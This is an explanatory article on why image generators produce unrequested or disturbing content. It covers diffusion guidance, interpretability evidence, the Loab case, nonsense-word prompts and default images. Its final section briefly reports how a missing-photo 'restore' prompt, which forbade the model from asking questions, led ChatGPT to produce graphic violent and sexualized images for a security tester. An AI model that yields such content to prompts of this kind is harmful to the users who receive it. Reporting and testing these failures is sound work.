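# Unexpected and hidden content in AI-generated images: what interpretability can and cannot explain

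## How an image generator works and what counts as explaining its output

In April 2022, the artist Steph Maj Swanson asked a text-to-image model for the opposite of a phrase. By Swanson's account, the model returned several pictures of the same devastated-looking woman, whom Swanson named Loab. In 2026, people asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore a photograph without attaching one, and the chatbots returned invented scenes, some of them very unpleasant (Android Authority, *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*).

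A text-to-image model is a machine learning model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. LAION-5B, one of the largest open collections, holds more than five billion image-text pairs. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion brought the technology to a wide public in 2022. Most generators from that period are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps to produce a picture.

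Such a model learns what a face or a bowl looks like through training, which adjusts a very large set of unlabeled numbers until the pictures come out right. Nobody writes rules for these objects, so when an unrequested face appears, the developer has no line of code to look up. Interpretability research tries to explain what trained networks do, and its mechanistic branch looks inside them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, sets that branch the demanding standard of finding the components whose activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) are causally responsible for a behavior.

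### From prompt to picture

In *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) sent the prompt "A pig farm" one hundred times to DALL-E 3, which was then ChatGPT's image generator. GPT-4, a language model, almost always rewrote the prompt into a longer description before the image model received it. One version included "spotted pigs of varying sizes lazily wallowing in the mud". OpenAI added the rewriting step to enrich the pictures, keep out public figures and brands, and reduce bias in how the model depicts people. OpenAI mentions the step in its documentation for programmers but did not tell ordinary users of the ChatGPT website or app about it.

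Newer systems can add even more at this stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the safety document for a generator released in 2026, describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt to produce the final image, so the user's own words may be a small part of what the image is based on.

The generators behind ChatGPT and Gemini are proprietary, so the later stages are easier to follow in Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and inspect its parameters. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, fills a grid with noise. The same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture. The grid is much smaller than the final image because the model works on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent.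 A network called the denoiser then runs on the grid repeatedly. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) used 28 runs per image in its experiments on the medium-sized version of the model. Finally, a decoder expands the latent into pixels.

What the denoiser does at each step follows from how developers train it. They take a training picture, compress it into a latent $z_0$, and mix in noise:

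$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a grid of random numbers from a normal distribution, $t$ marks how far the noising has gone, $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture remains and $\sigma_t$ how much noise comes in. For small $t$ the picture is nearly intact. For the largest $t$ almost nothing but noise is left. The denoiser receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the value of $t$ and the embedding of the caption, and has to predict the noise $\varepsilon$. Training corrects its parameters according to how far the prediction misses. (Stable Diffusion 3.5 predicts a combination of the noise and the clean latent, from which the noise follows by arithmetic.)

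Predicting the noise helps because an accurate estimate of the noise gives an accurate estimate of the clean image. Suppose one number in the grid has a clean value of 2, the noise is −1, $\alpha_t$ is 0.8 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.6. The noisy value is then 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the denoiser predicts the noise correctly, solving the formula for the clean value gives (1.0 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 2. If it predicts −0.5 instead, the estimate is about 1.6.

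Generation applies the same procedure to pure noise, with no picture underneath. At each step the sampler, the program that controls the loop, uses the denoiser to predict the noise, removes part of the predicted noise and feeds the result back in. At the first step, an enormous number of pictures would fit the noise equally well, so the best prediction is something like their average, which looks like a blur. With each step fewer pictures remain possible, and chance patterns in the starting noise can determine where a pig stands or whether there is a pig in the corner at all. Most generators also use guidance, which strengthens or reverses the prompt's effect by comparing predictions made with and without the prompt.

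Details that nobody asked for are therefore normal. Yamamoto and colleagues report that for the prompt "capital letter a", the model drew the letter in dark green. The prompt named no color, but the letter had to have one. A woman's face is a far stranger result when the user asked for the opposite of a logo, but the model filled it in too. An explanation has to show why the model filled in a face rather than something more ordinary.

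Developers can filter both the requests an image generator receives and the images it is trained on. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists among its safeguards that ChatGPT refuses sensitive requests before any image is generated. OpenAI also filtered sexual imagery out of the training data, but this filter removed a disproportionate number of images of women, and the model then generated women less often. OpenAI relaxed the filter and reports that this bias decreased. When something is unexpectedly missing from a generated image, the cause can therefore be a decision made before training began.

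### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

Denoisers come in two main designs, and the difference matters for interpreting them. Older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 use a U-Net. Its "down" blocks shrink the grid in stages, a middle block works on the coarsest version, and "up" blocks enlarge it. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the down blocks to the up blocks. The prompt enters through cross-attention, in which each position in the picture draws on the embeddings of the words.

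Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, a model family from Black Forest Labs, use a diffusion transformer instead. This network cuts the latent into small patches, commonly around a thousand, and treats them as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model treats text. The sequence keeps its length through a stack of similar blocks, 24 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In each block, attention heads move information between tokens, including between words and patches, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately.

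A transformer has no up blocks, so a discovery about the up blocks of a U-Net has no obvious counterpart there. Even within one U-Net, the location of a concept can vary. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained a small modification to add spectacles to whatever character SDXL-Turbo was drawing. For the lion Simba it worked in the down blocks, and for Jack Sparrow it worked best in the up blocks. Two characters are a small sample, but the difference is reason to doubt any claim to have found the single place where a model represents spectacles.

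Prakash and colleagues also say that research on diffusion models is more scattered than research on language models, and they attribute this to how the systems are built. A researcher can alter the text encoder, denoiser, latent, decoder or guidance at any denoising step. Most existing tools cover only one of these parts, at fixed layers or steps.

### Unexpected, hidden and disturbing

Unexpected, hidden and disturbing content are different things, though people tend to conflate them when they talk about strange AI pictures. Content is *unexpected* if the prompt does not imply it. It is *hidden* if it is in the picture but viewers cannot see it, like some watermarks, or if the model has stored it but does not normally produce it, like a training photograph that appears only under an odd prompt. It is *disturbing* if viewers find it so. Viewers disagree about this, and no measurement of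 pixels or activations can settle it.

The pig farm example shows that unexpected, hidden and disturbing content can be different things. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, 99% of the pictures showed pigs outdoors. The words "a pig farm" do not imply mud and open fields, and real farms mostly lack them. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026) cites US government data from 2012 in which more than 99% of young and fattening pigs lived in facilities without outdoor access. The outdoor scenes were therefore unexpected, but they were in plain view and would upset hardly anyone. DALL-E 3 could also draw pigs behind metal railings on concrete floors but almost never did in ordinary use, so that scene was hidden in the sense of being stored but not normally produced. Many viewers would find it more disturbing than the outdoor scenes,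 although it is more accurate.

Whether something counts as unexpected also depends on which prompt you compare it with. The user's prompt didn't mention mud, but GPT-4's version did, and the image model followed that version. Someone who examined only the image model would find nothing wrong.

### Four questions about one picture

"Why did it draw that?" can mean at least four things:

1. Which part of the input mattered? The input includes the seed and any attached picture as well as the words.
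2. Which training data mattered?
3. Which internal components carried the content?
4. What would have happened otherwise?

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts the questions about input, data and components into one formal scheme. For a model's output $f(x)$ on an input $x$, one can assign a score $\phi_i(x)$ to each piece of the input, $\psi_j(x)$ to each training example, or $\gamma_k(x)$ to each component. Different research communities developed the three kinds of score under different names, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the techniques are largely the same. The simplest is to remove or alter a piece of the input, a training example or a component and measure how much the output changes.

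These tests require very different amounts of computation. Testing a word means deleting it and generating one more picture. Testing a component means replacing its output during a run. Testing a training picture properly means leaving it out and training the model again from the start. Repeating this for each picture in a collection of billions is impractical, so researchers use approximations.

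In a hypothetical case, a user types "a bowl of lemons on a kitchen table, old photograph" and gets the lemons, the table, and a pale face in the dark window behind them. The user keeps the same seed and deletes parts of the prompt one at a time. The face remains without "lemons" but disappears without "old photograph". This shows that the phrase affects whether the face appears, but several explanations fit that result. Old photographs in the training data may mostly show people, so the model tends to add one. Or one portrait may occur there hundreds of times, and the face may be a near-copy of it. Deleting words cannot distinguish between these explanations, though the difference would matter a great deal to the woman in the portrait.

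Suppose next that a developer with an unlimited budget retrains the model without that portrait, and the face disappears. This shows where the face came from, but not how the network gets from the words "old photograph" to a face in a window, or which other prompts would have the same effect. The developer has to examine the network's components to learn that. If replacing the output of four attention heads removes the face and leaves the lemons unchanged, the developer has found something to repair. But many different training sets could have produced heads that behave this way, so someone who examined only the heads could not trace the face back to the portrait.

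When the same prompt is run with the next seed, the window is empty, and over a hundred seeds the face appears three times. So the prompt made the face possible, and the noise determined whether it appeared. This is useful to anyone who has to estimate how often users will see the face, but it does not help explain the portrait or the heads.

Image generators are unusually well suited to testing what caused a feature of the output. An investigator running the model on a computer can generate the same image again with one word of the prompt changed and the seed and settings kept the same, so any difference comes from that word. A doctor can't do this with a drug, because the same patient can't both take it and go without it. Users of chat services that hide the seed and settings can't do it either, and can only compare separate images whose differences may have other causes.

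Even with full access, asking whether the face would be there without a given factor can mislead in two ways. First, far too many things pass this test. Removing the decoder removes the face, but also the lemons and everything else, so a useful test has to check that the rest of the picture survived. Second, real causes sometimes fail the test. If the portrait occurs twice in the training data and one copy would have been enough, leaving out either copy changes nothing, and both get a score near zero. Zhang and colleagues note that leaving out one example at a time generally misses interactions between examples. Methods that test many combinations can catch them, but $n$ examples have $2^n$ possible subsets.

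### Correlation and intervention

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in the denoiser that is active whenever a face appears in a window. The unit might cause the face. It might also respond to a face that other parts of the network are already drawing, or it might respond to "old photograph" and have no effect on the picture. All three would produce the same correlation. If the researcher switches the unit off and the face still appears, that is strong evidence against the claim that the unit causes it.

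*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of how a model reasons about chess, distinguishes correlational from causal evidence. Correlational evidence shows that an internal quantity rises and falls with some property. Causal evidence shows that changing only that quantity changes the output in the predicted direction. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) similarly warns against assuming that a network uses whatever information a researcher can read out of its activations. Interpretability research has repeatedly produced such false positives, which researchers compare to a brain scan that seemed to show a dead salmon reacting to photographs.

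This mistake is common in published work. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which has association at the bottom, then intervention, then counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Papers often present evidence of association as if it supported claims about intervention or counterfactuals. As a result, a fix that looked effective on a benchmark can later fail on inputs of a different kind.

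The farm pictures show how an intervention can change the explanation for an image. Before Sheng and colleagues' study, other researchers had predicted that generators would draw idyllic farms, because common image datasets mostly show farm animals outdoors. Pictures of pigs in mud fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with the explanation that the prompt had been rewritten. Sheng and colleagues added an instruction to use the prompt as it stood, which stopped the rewriting in all of the dairy farm cases and 99% of the pig farm cases. With the instruction added, 96% of the pig farm pictures showed animals indoors, up from almost none. For dairy farms, 60% did, with a margin of about ten points either way.

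The size of that change is strong evidence that the rewriting step caused most of the idyllic imagery, but the image model also made errors of its own. With rewriting blocked, only 29% of the pictures for "A dairy farm in New Zealand" showed cows on pasture, although 99% of dairy cows there have access to it. In this case the image model erred in the opposite direction, and the rewritten prompts were more accurate. The instruction not to rewrite failed when the prompt asked for the reality of what most farms look like. GPT-4 kept rewriting, and about four in five pictures still showed animals outdoors. OpenAI has not published the full instructions it gave GPT-4, so it remains unknown why the rewrites favored mud.

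The same logic applies to the components inside a denoiser. Yamamoto and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door, and generated both pictures from the same noise. They estimated how much each of 1,375 components of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium contributed to the difference. To test these estimates, they replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components in one run with those from the other run, at every denoising step. Swapping the top four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 7.5% for four random components. With 32 components, the figures were 86% and 12.5%.

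The gap over random swaps matters most because it rules out the possibility that almost any disturbance would have turned the door blue. But a language model judged the pictures, with no check by human viewers, and the experiment covered only five attributes in one image model. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had written the red door into the prompt, an advantage they wouldn't have with an unrequested face in the window.

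A single intervention can also mislead. Someone who swaps or silences a component must choose what to replace it with and what to measure, and *The Weight of Silence* points to work showing that these choices alone can change the conclusion. For example, setting a unit to zero may push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and the face may vanish because the whole picture is degraded. A careful researcher would also try replacing the unit's activity with its value from a run where the window stayed empty, and activating the unit in such a run to see whether a face appears.

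## Loab, invented words and other strange results of strange prompts

Loab began in April 2022, when Swanson typed the prompt "Brando::-1". The -1 is a negative weight, which steers the generator toward a picture as different as possible from the words. The result looked like a company logo, with a city skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson wondered whether the opposite of that logo would be Marlon Brando, and typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". This time the generator returned pictures of a sad-looking older woman with red cheeks. Her name, Loab, comes from a word printed in one of the pictures.

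### What Swanson published

Swanson told the story in a Twitter thread in September 2022. Many generators accept a picture as a prompt, alone or together with words. Swanson combined a picture of Loab with a friend's image of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, without text, and some of the results were extremely gory. The thread shows two of these, but Swanson held back others as too disturbing. Swanson then kept combining the results with other pictures. According to the thread, almost all the descendants contained a recognizable Loab, though she sometimes disappeared for a while and then came back.

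The thread mentions at least a thousand images with some trace of Loab but shows only a small selection, which Swanson chose. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* (2022) notes that many of the prompts are not public, and that nobody but Swanson knows whether other Loab-like pictures were less unsettling.

Swanson also never named the tool, saying this was to avoid starting a trend of people making gore with it. In Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?*, Swanson would neither confirm nor deny which model it was but said that Loab exists in several. That could mean that the negated logo prompt leads to her in several models, which would be remarkable, or, less remarkably, that several models can redraw her when given her picture. The thread's own example supports only the second reading, because it uses a modified version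 of Stable Diffusion that draws variations on an input picture.

Without the tool, seed and settings, nobody else can rerun the prompt with one word changed. The following explanation of the mechanism is therefore a reconstruction based on how negative weights usually work in diffusion models.

### What a negative weight does

Negative weights work through guidance. The usual form of guidance comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developer blanks out the caption for a random share of the pictures, so that one denoiser learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the denoiser makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

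$$e = e_u + w\,(e_c - e_u)$$

Here $e_u$ is the prediction without the prompt, $e_c$ is the prediction with it, and $w$ is the guidance weight. With $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect. With $w = 1$ the sampler uses the prompted prediction as it stands, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight that is smaller by one.)

The difference $e_c - e_u$ has a meaning in terms of probability. Removing noise moves a latent $z$ toward latents that are more probable given the training data. Each prediction is therefore, up to a scale factor $\sigma$, the reverse of the direction in which a log-probability rises fastest: $e_u \approx -\sigma \nabla \log p(z)$ and $e_c \approx -\sigma \nabla \log p(z \mid c)$, where $c$ is the prompt. Subtracting one from the other and applying Bayes' rule gives

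$$e_c - e_u \approx -\sigma \nabla \log p(c \mid z)$$

The term $p(c \mid z)$ is the probability that a latent $z$ belongs with a given prompt, such as "logo", rather than with some other caption. Guidance therefore adds a push toward latents that are easier to recognize as logos. Over a whole run, the sampler draws a picture $x$ with probability roughly proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$. This is approximate because a neural network's predictions need not be the exact gradient of any probability.

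With $w = -1$ the proportion becomes $p(x)/p(c \mid x)$. If a picture of a sad woman and a picture of a bowl of soup are equally unlike a logo, dividing by $p(c \mid x)$ changes their probabilities by the same factor, so the woman is as likely relative to the soup as she would be with no prompt.

The same thing shows up in a single step. Suppose a latent had only two numbers, one for how much the picture resembles a logo and one for how much it resembles a face. Let $e_u = (0.1, -0.3)$ and $e_c = (-0.5, -0.3)$. The sampler subtracts the prediction, so a negative entry makes the corresponding number grow. Without a prompt, the picture drifts slightly away from logos and toward a face. With $w = -1$,

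$$e = (0.1, -0.3) - \big[(-0.5, -0.3) - (0.1, -0.3)\big] = (0.7, -0.3)$$

The picture now moves quickly away from logos, but its movement toward a face is 0.3, the same as without a prompt. The negated prompt sets only the movement along the logo direction, and the movement toward a face comes from the model's defaults. A real latent has thousands of numbers, but the negated prompt still pushes along only one direction at each step.

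That direction can combine moving away from a logo with moving toward a face. Logos seldom contain realistic faces, so a prompt for a logo may weaken the pull toward a face. If $e_c$ is $(-0.5, -0.1)$ instead, the same calculation gives $(0.7, -0.5)$, and the push toward a face grows from 0.3 to 0.5. This makes a portrait a less surprising result of Swanson's prompt, but it doesn't explain why the portrait shows this particular woman. The opposite of the opposite of Brando also need not be Brando, because a great many pictures are unlike a logo and very few of them show him.

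All of this assumes the minus sign acts on the guidance weight. If a tool applied it to the prompt's embedding instead, the arithmetic would be different.

Reversing the sign of guidance does more than cancel a concept. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, point out that ordinary guidance pulls hardest on pictures that fit the prompt least, which makes sense when the aim is to reach it. With the sign reversed, guidance pushes hardest on pictures that are already far from the concept and need no push. Dividing by $p(c \mid x)$ has the same flaw. If one picture has a 1 in 10 chance of going with the prompt "logo" and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance, neither looks much like a logo, but the division favors the second by a factor of a hundred.

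In *ContrastiveCFG*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small artificial dataset of red and blue points. Two clusters were entirely blue, and a third mixed both colors. When they guided the sampler away from red, the blue clusters also moved from their original positions, so the sampler was producing points unlike any in the data. Koulischer and colleagues found a similar failure in one dimension but warn that it may be less severe in many dimensions. Still, a strange picture made with a lone negative weight may not closely resemble anything in the training set, because the sampler can end up where the model has seen little or no data.

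Most people use negative prompts in a milder form, writing one prompt for what they want and another for what they don't, because models often ignore the word "without". In an example from Koulischer and colleagues, a prompt for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache" almost always produces a man with one. According to *VSF* (2025), common software replaces $e_u$ with the prediction for the unwanted prompt, so the sampler moves away from the unwanted description and toward the wanted one. The wanted prompt then determines much of the picture, but Swanson's published prompts didn't include one.

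Even the milder form can add the object it is meant to exclude. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) describes a case in which "Glasses" was the negative prompt for only the first three steps. The finished picture contained glasses, while the same run without the negative prompt did not. The proposed reason is that the early steps push the latent far away from glasses, and the prediction for the wanted prompt then points back toward them.

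### Explanations for the face and the gore

In a newsletter post the week the thread appeared, the journalist Max Read suggested that generators are geared toward pleasant pictures, so whatever lies farthest from their usual output will tend to be unpleasant. Many developers tune their models on people's ratings, and Right Click Save's *Off-Grid Aesthetics* describes how this narrows the output to what raters liked before. Read's idea explains the mood of the first pictures fairly well, although Swanson thought the woman in them looked like an average person who was very sad. It explains the gore poorly because, by the published account, the gory pictures came from combining images without a negative weight.

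A researcher could easily test this explanation on an open-weight model with versions from before and after such tuning. They would negate the same few hundred prompts in both versions, with the same seeds, and have people rate the pictures without knowing which version made them. If the untuned version produces just as many unpleasant pictures, tuning is not the cause.

Read also passed on Matthew Skala's geometric argument that, in many spaces, the same few points are the farthest from many different starting points. The blog post *Full-Stack Media Ecology*, by Concerned Netizen, illustrates this with an oval. Wherever you start inside the oval, the farthest spot on its edge is near one of the two tips. For the same reason, unrelated negated prompts might all lead to the same few pictures.

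The argument depends heavily on the shape of the space. On the surface of a sphere, every point has its own opposite, so nothing converges. *'Haunted' AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) reports that one of the creators of CLIP, the network that links text and images in DALL-E 2, has described its space as a globe. Guidance also pushes in a direction that changes from step to step, rather than searching for a farthest point. Skala himself conceded that the geometry doesn't explain why the end point should be Loab, or why she should be unpleasant.

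Swanson pictured Loab as an "island" in the model's latent space, close to violent imagery. This might mean that the training data contained a dense cluster of similar faces, or many copies of one portrait that the model had memorized. If so, prompts without negation should sometimes produce the face too. A researcher could test this by generating several thousand images each from negated prompts, an empty prompt and a vague prompt such as "a person", all with random seeds, and using face-matching software to count how often the same woman appears. If she appears in all three sets, that supports the cluster explanation. If she appears only with negated prompts, but as often for trucks and soups as for logos, that supports Skala's argument. If only the DIGITA PNTICS prompt produces her, that counts against both explanations.

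Swanson's prompt returned Loab several times, but this is weaker evidence for a cluster than it seems. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance makes pictures less varied. They tested positive weights, but a strongly negative weight could plausibly have a similar effect.

Most of the thread concerns what happened after Swanson began using Loab's picture as a prompt, and a much simpler explanation is possible for those results. Read remarks that if you keep combining a creepy-looking woman with other images, it is no great surprise when parts of her persist. The thread lacks a control for this. Someone could combine portraits of other sad-looking people with the same glass tunnel, using the same seeds and number of generations. If those faces persist just as long and the images are just as bloody, Loab has no special connection to violence. The tunnel picture also needs a control, since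 the thread includes no results for combining it with a cheerful face.

Choosing which pictures to post could also explain much of the horror. If, hypothetically, one combination in fifty came out gory, a thousand combinations would produce about twenty gory pictures, more than enough for a frightening thread. Many of the posted pictures are unsettling but do not look much like Loab, as Read notes. Pfefferkorn and Sunde observe that the figure in the first published picture is androgynous, with stubble on the lip and jaw, and that Swanson and then the press made it a woman in a horror story. Critics quoted by Smithsonian Magazine objected to treating a face with a visible skin condition as frightening.

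Researchers could use a complete log of Swanson's outputs to determine how much the selection mattered. Without one, they could mix a random sample of the pictures with unrelated portraits and ask people who had never heard of Loab which ones show the same person.

Reuse of Loab's image, together with selection, seems enough to explain her persistence and the gore, though without a control this is a judgment about plausibility. The first batch of pictures is harder to explain. Guidance arithmetic gives a reason to expect something other than a logo, possibly a person, but nothing published explains why the result was Loab.

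### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

Loab came from ordinary words with a minus sign attached. The same spring, Daras and Dimakis (2022) at the University of Texas at Austin reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that nonsense words could produce quite specific pictures. The model was known to draw gibberish when a picture was supposed to contain writing. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the gibberish in the picture as a new prompt. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds.

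"Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" appeared to mean bugs or pests. When a prompt joined a phrase that appeared to mean birds to this one with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. A prompt for two whales talking about food produced subtitles that read roughly "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", and using that string as a prompt produced images of seafood.

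Daras and Dimakis found that the bug phrase gave bugs in only about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest, and that in some styles the bird phrase gave flying insects. They wrote that the method often failed and that finding reliable phrases took a lot of experimentation, so the published phrases were selected from an unknown number of attempts.

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried to repeat the whale example. IFLScience's *Text to Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* reports that he had to keep generating images before he got any readable text. That text was "Evve waeles", which he took for nonsense or a garbled "whales". He also found that adding words such as "3D render" to some of the phrases changed what they produced. According to Analytics India Magazine, his best guess was random chance. But he agreed that "Apoploe vesrreaitais"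 returned birds every time.

Daras and Dimakis claimed that certain nonsense strings reliably produce certain pictures, and even their critic confirmed this for the bird phrase. They also suggested that the gibberish inside a picture means something, so that the farmers might be talking about birds. Joscha Bach (2022), a cognitive scientist, accepted the bird result but rejected this second idea. He argued that DALL-E 2 assembled letters and parts of letters too coarsely to spell, and that it drew different "secret words" each time. On the published evidence, he was probably right. A fair test would use every string from several hundred pictures of farmers as a prompt, along with strings from pictures of unrelated subjects. People who didn't know where each string came from would then judge whether the farmers' strings produced pictures of farm produce more often.

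The most likely explanation for the birds involves how a text encoder splits a prompt into pieces called tokens. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* explains that DALL-E 2 did this with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a large body of text. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare or invented word is split into several fragments, which the encoder has already processed as parts of real words. "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name for the bird family that includes swifts, so a fragment the two share could carry some association with birds. Daras and Dimakis made a compatible conjecture, that the encoder's vector for the phrase is close to its vector for "bird".

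DALL-E 2 also had no way to flag text it couldn't interpret. It converted every string into a vector and generated an image from it. Given enough strings, some were bound to produce vectors close to those of recognizable concepts.

Later work on an open-weight model supports part of this account. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) took pairs of nouns, such as "armour" and "spider", and gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 embeddings that lay between the two and corresponded to no word. At the exact midpoint, 62% of the pairs gave blended pictures, such as an armored spider. The criterion was lenient, since a pair needed only two blended pictures out of ten, and software decided whether a picture showed each noun. Still, the result shows that an embedding without a word can give a picture with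 a recognizable subject. This experiment didn't test whether an invented word lands between the meanings of its fragments, because the midpoints were computed from real words.

The fragment account also may not explain everything. The Conversation reports that deleting single letters from the gibberish spoiled the pictures in very specific ways, and that the words did not always combine into coherent scenes. Deleting a letter can change how the whole string splits into fragments, so the first observation may still fit the account. Outsiders could not inspect DALL-E 2's encoder in 2022, but one could test the account without doing so by inventing a few hundred words that share a fragment with bird names and a few hundred that use the same letters in another order, then comparing how many birds each set produces.

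### Default images

Many invented words produce the same picture as other, unrelated words, whereas "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has a subject of its own. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) calls these shared pictures default images and is the first study of them, conducted on the commercial generator Midjourney.

The researchers wrote 130 prompts that a user might plausibly type but that the model would probably not know. The prompts included rare names, misspelled words, web addresses, abbreviations, words in Finnish and Tagalog, and "glitch tokens", which are strings known to confuse language models. The researchers used a search tool covering 5.8 billion captioned images to choose terms that were absent or scarce in common training data. The model generated four images for each prompt, and two of the researchers sorted all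 520 by resemblance and found ten recurring motifs. In one, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", a woman wears a bird in place of a hat.

All 130 prompts used the same seed. When Simonen and colleagues kept a prompt and changed the seed, they got different default images. These shared some motifs, but a viewer might not connect them with each other. Adding a style, such as cubism, changed the look but kept the motif. Adding words the model had learned usually made the default image disappear.

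The guidance formula may explain this result. If an unknown word barely changes the denoiser's prediction, $e_c$ is almost equal to $e_u$, and multiplying their difference by any ordinary weight still gives almost zero. The picture then depends on the starting noise and the model's defaults. Two different unknown words with the same seed would give nearly the same picture, and a new seed would give a new one, which is what Simonen and colleagues observed. This explanation is a conjecture because Midjourney does not publish its internals. Simonen and colleagues likewise could only infer that gaps in the training data were responsible. On an open-weight model, a researcher could measure the difference between $e_c$ and $e_u$ for known and unknown words, and compare the default images with pictures generated from an empty prompt and the same seed.

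The fragment account and the default-image account could both be true, each for different words. "Apoploe" may contain a fragment with a strong association. "Kinkku", the Finnish word for ham, produced default images in the study, perhaps because it contains no such fragment.

To see whether ordinary users run into the same thing, Simonen and colleagues collected 757,728 Midjourney pictures made from short prompts between July 2022 and March 2025. They grouped pictures that looked alike, then removed every group in which one word appeared in at least half of the prompts and every group whose prompts were similar in meaning. This left 4,715 groups containing about 5% of the pictures. That figure applies to this filtered collection and is weak evidence about Midjourney as a whole. It may also be too high, because the language model that compared the meanings works best in English and over half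 of the prompts appeared to be in other languages. The model could have treated a French and an English request for the same thing as unrelated.

People do not always notice a default image. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 survey participants a prompt for a woman with a black raven on her head, next to a picture made with the nonsense word "Greagoft" in place of "raven". Average satisfaction was 4.9 out of 7, slightly above the 4.6 for a picture made from the exact prompt shown. When the mismatch was easier to see, satisfaction fell to 2.6. A viewer who expects a raven, or Loab, may accept a fairly loose resemblance.

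The recurring motifs in the large collection included portraits, dreamlike cities, endless staircases and what looked like the same person in picture after picture. A recurring sad woman would fit that list, and Loab may have been a default image of whatever model Swanson used. But none of the ten motifs from the fixed-seed experiment appeared among the users' pictures, most of which had random seeds. So if Loab depended on the seed Swanson happened to get, even a researcher with the right model could search thousands of its pictures without finding her.

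## Disturbing pictures made from a photograph that was never attached

Default images come from prompts with words the model doesn't know. In the missing-photograph requests of spring 2026, the prompt had no subject because users didn't attach the photograph. Sometimes the chatbot replied that it had received no photograph, but other times it invented one.

*Gemini's Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given* (Ludditus, 2026) describes an early, harmless case. Ludditus asked Gemini to redraw an attached image so that a fat cat was afraid of a mouse, but had not attached one. Nano Banana 2, Google's image model, produced a picture anyway. Ludditus complained to Gemini only that it had given no warning.

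Then a request to restore a photograph spread on X. Android Authority traces it to a post by Kris Kashtanova. Imperatrice's *Ne demandez pas à ChatGPT ou Gemini de restaurer une image vide* (2026) dates it to May, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0. TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026) describes the results as often grotesque and surreal. One showed a naked man with the head of a fish.

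Android Authority tried the request on ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT kept replying that it had received no image, even when the reporter insisted that there was one. When the reporter uploaded a blank white image and asked ChatGPT to restore it, every scene it produced was weird, and some were disgusting. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged but drew random scenes when nothing was attached. Most were odd and fairly harmless, but the third was so extreme that the outlet decided not to publish it.

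On June 18, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, got ChatGPT to produce graphic violent and sexualized pictures that the request did not describe. OpenAI told the BBC that it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard said it could still get worrying pictures after that.

These reports show that both systems could produce such pictures, but not how often they did. People are more likely to post a picture of a man with a fish's head than an ordinary portrait, and a reporter who gets only ordinary portraits may not write an article.

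### Why the chatbots drew a picture at all

TechNews reports that the request that spread on X told the model not to ask questions or request another upload. Android Authority suspects that this instruction, together with the command to create an image, caused the glitch. This is plausible because the instruction rules out the most sensible reply, which is to ask for the photograph. But Ludditus's request contained no such instruction, and Gemini still drew a picture. Android Authority's reporter used the request from X, and ChatGPT replied that the image was missing. The instruction may make a picture more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation.

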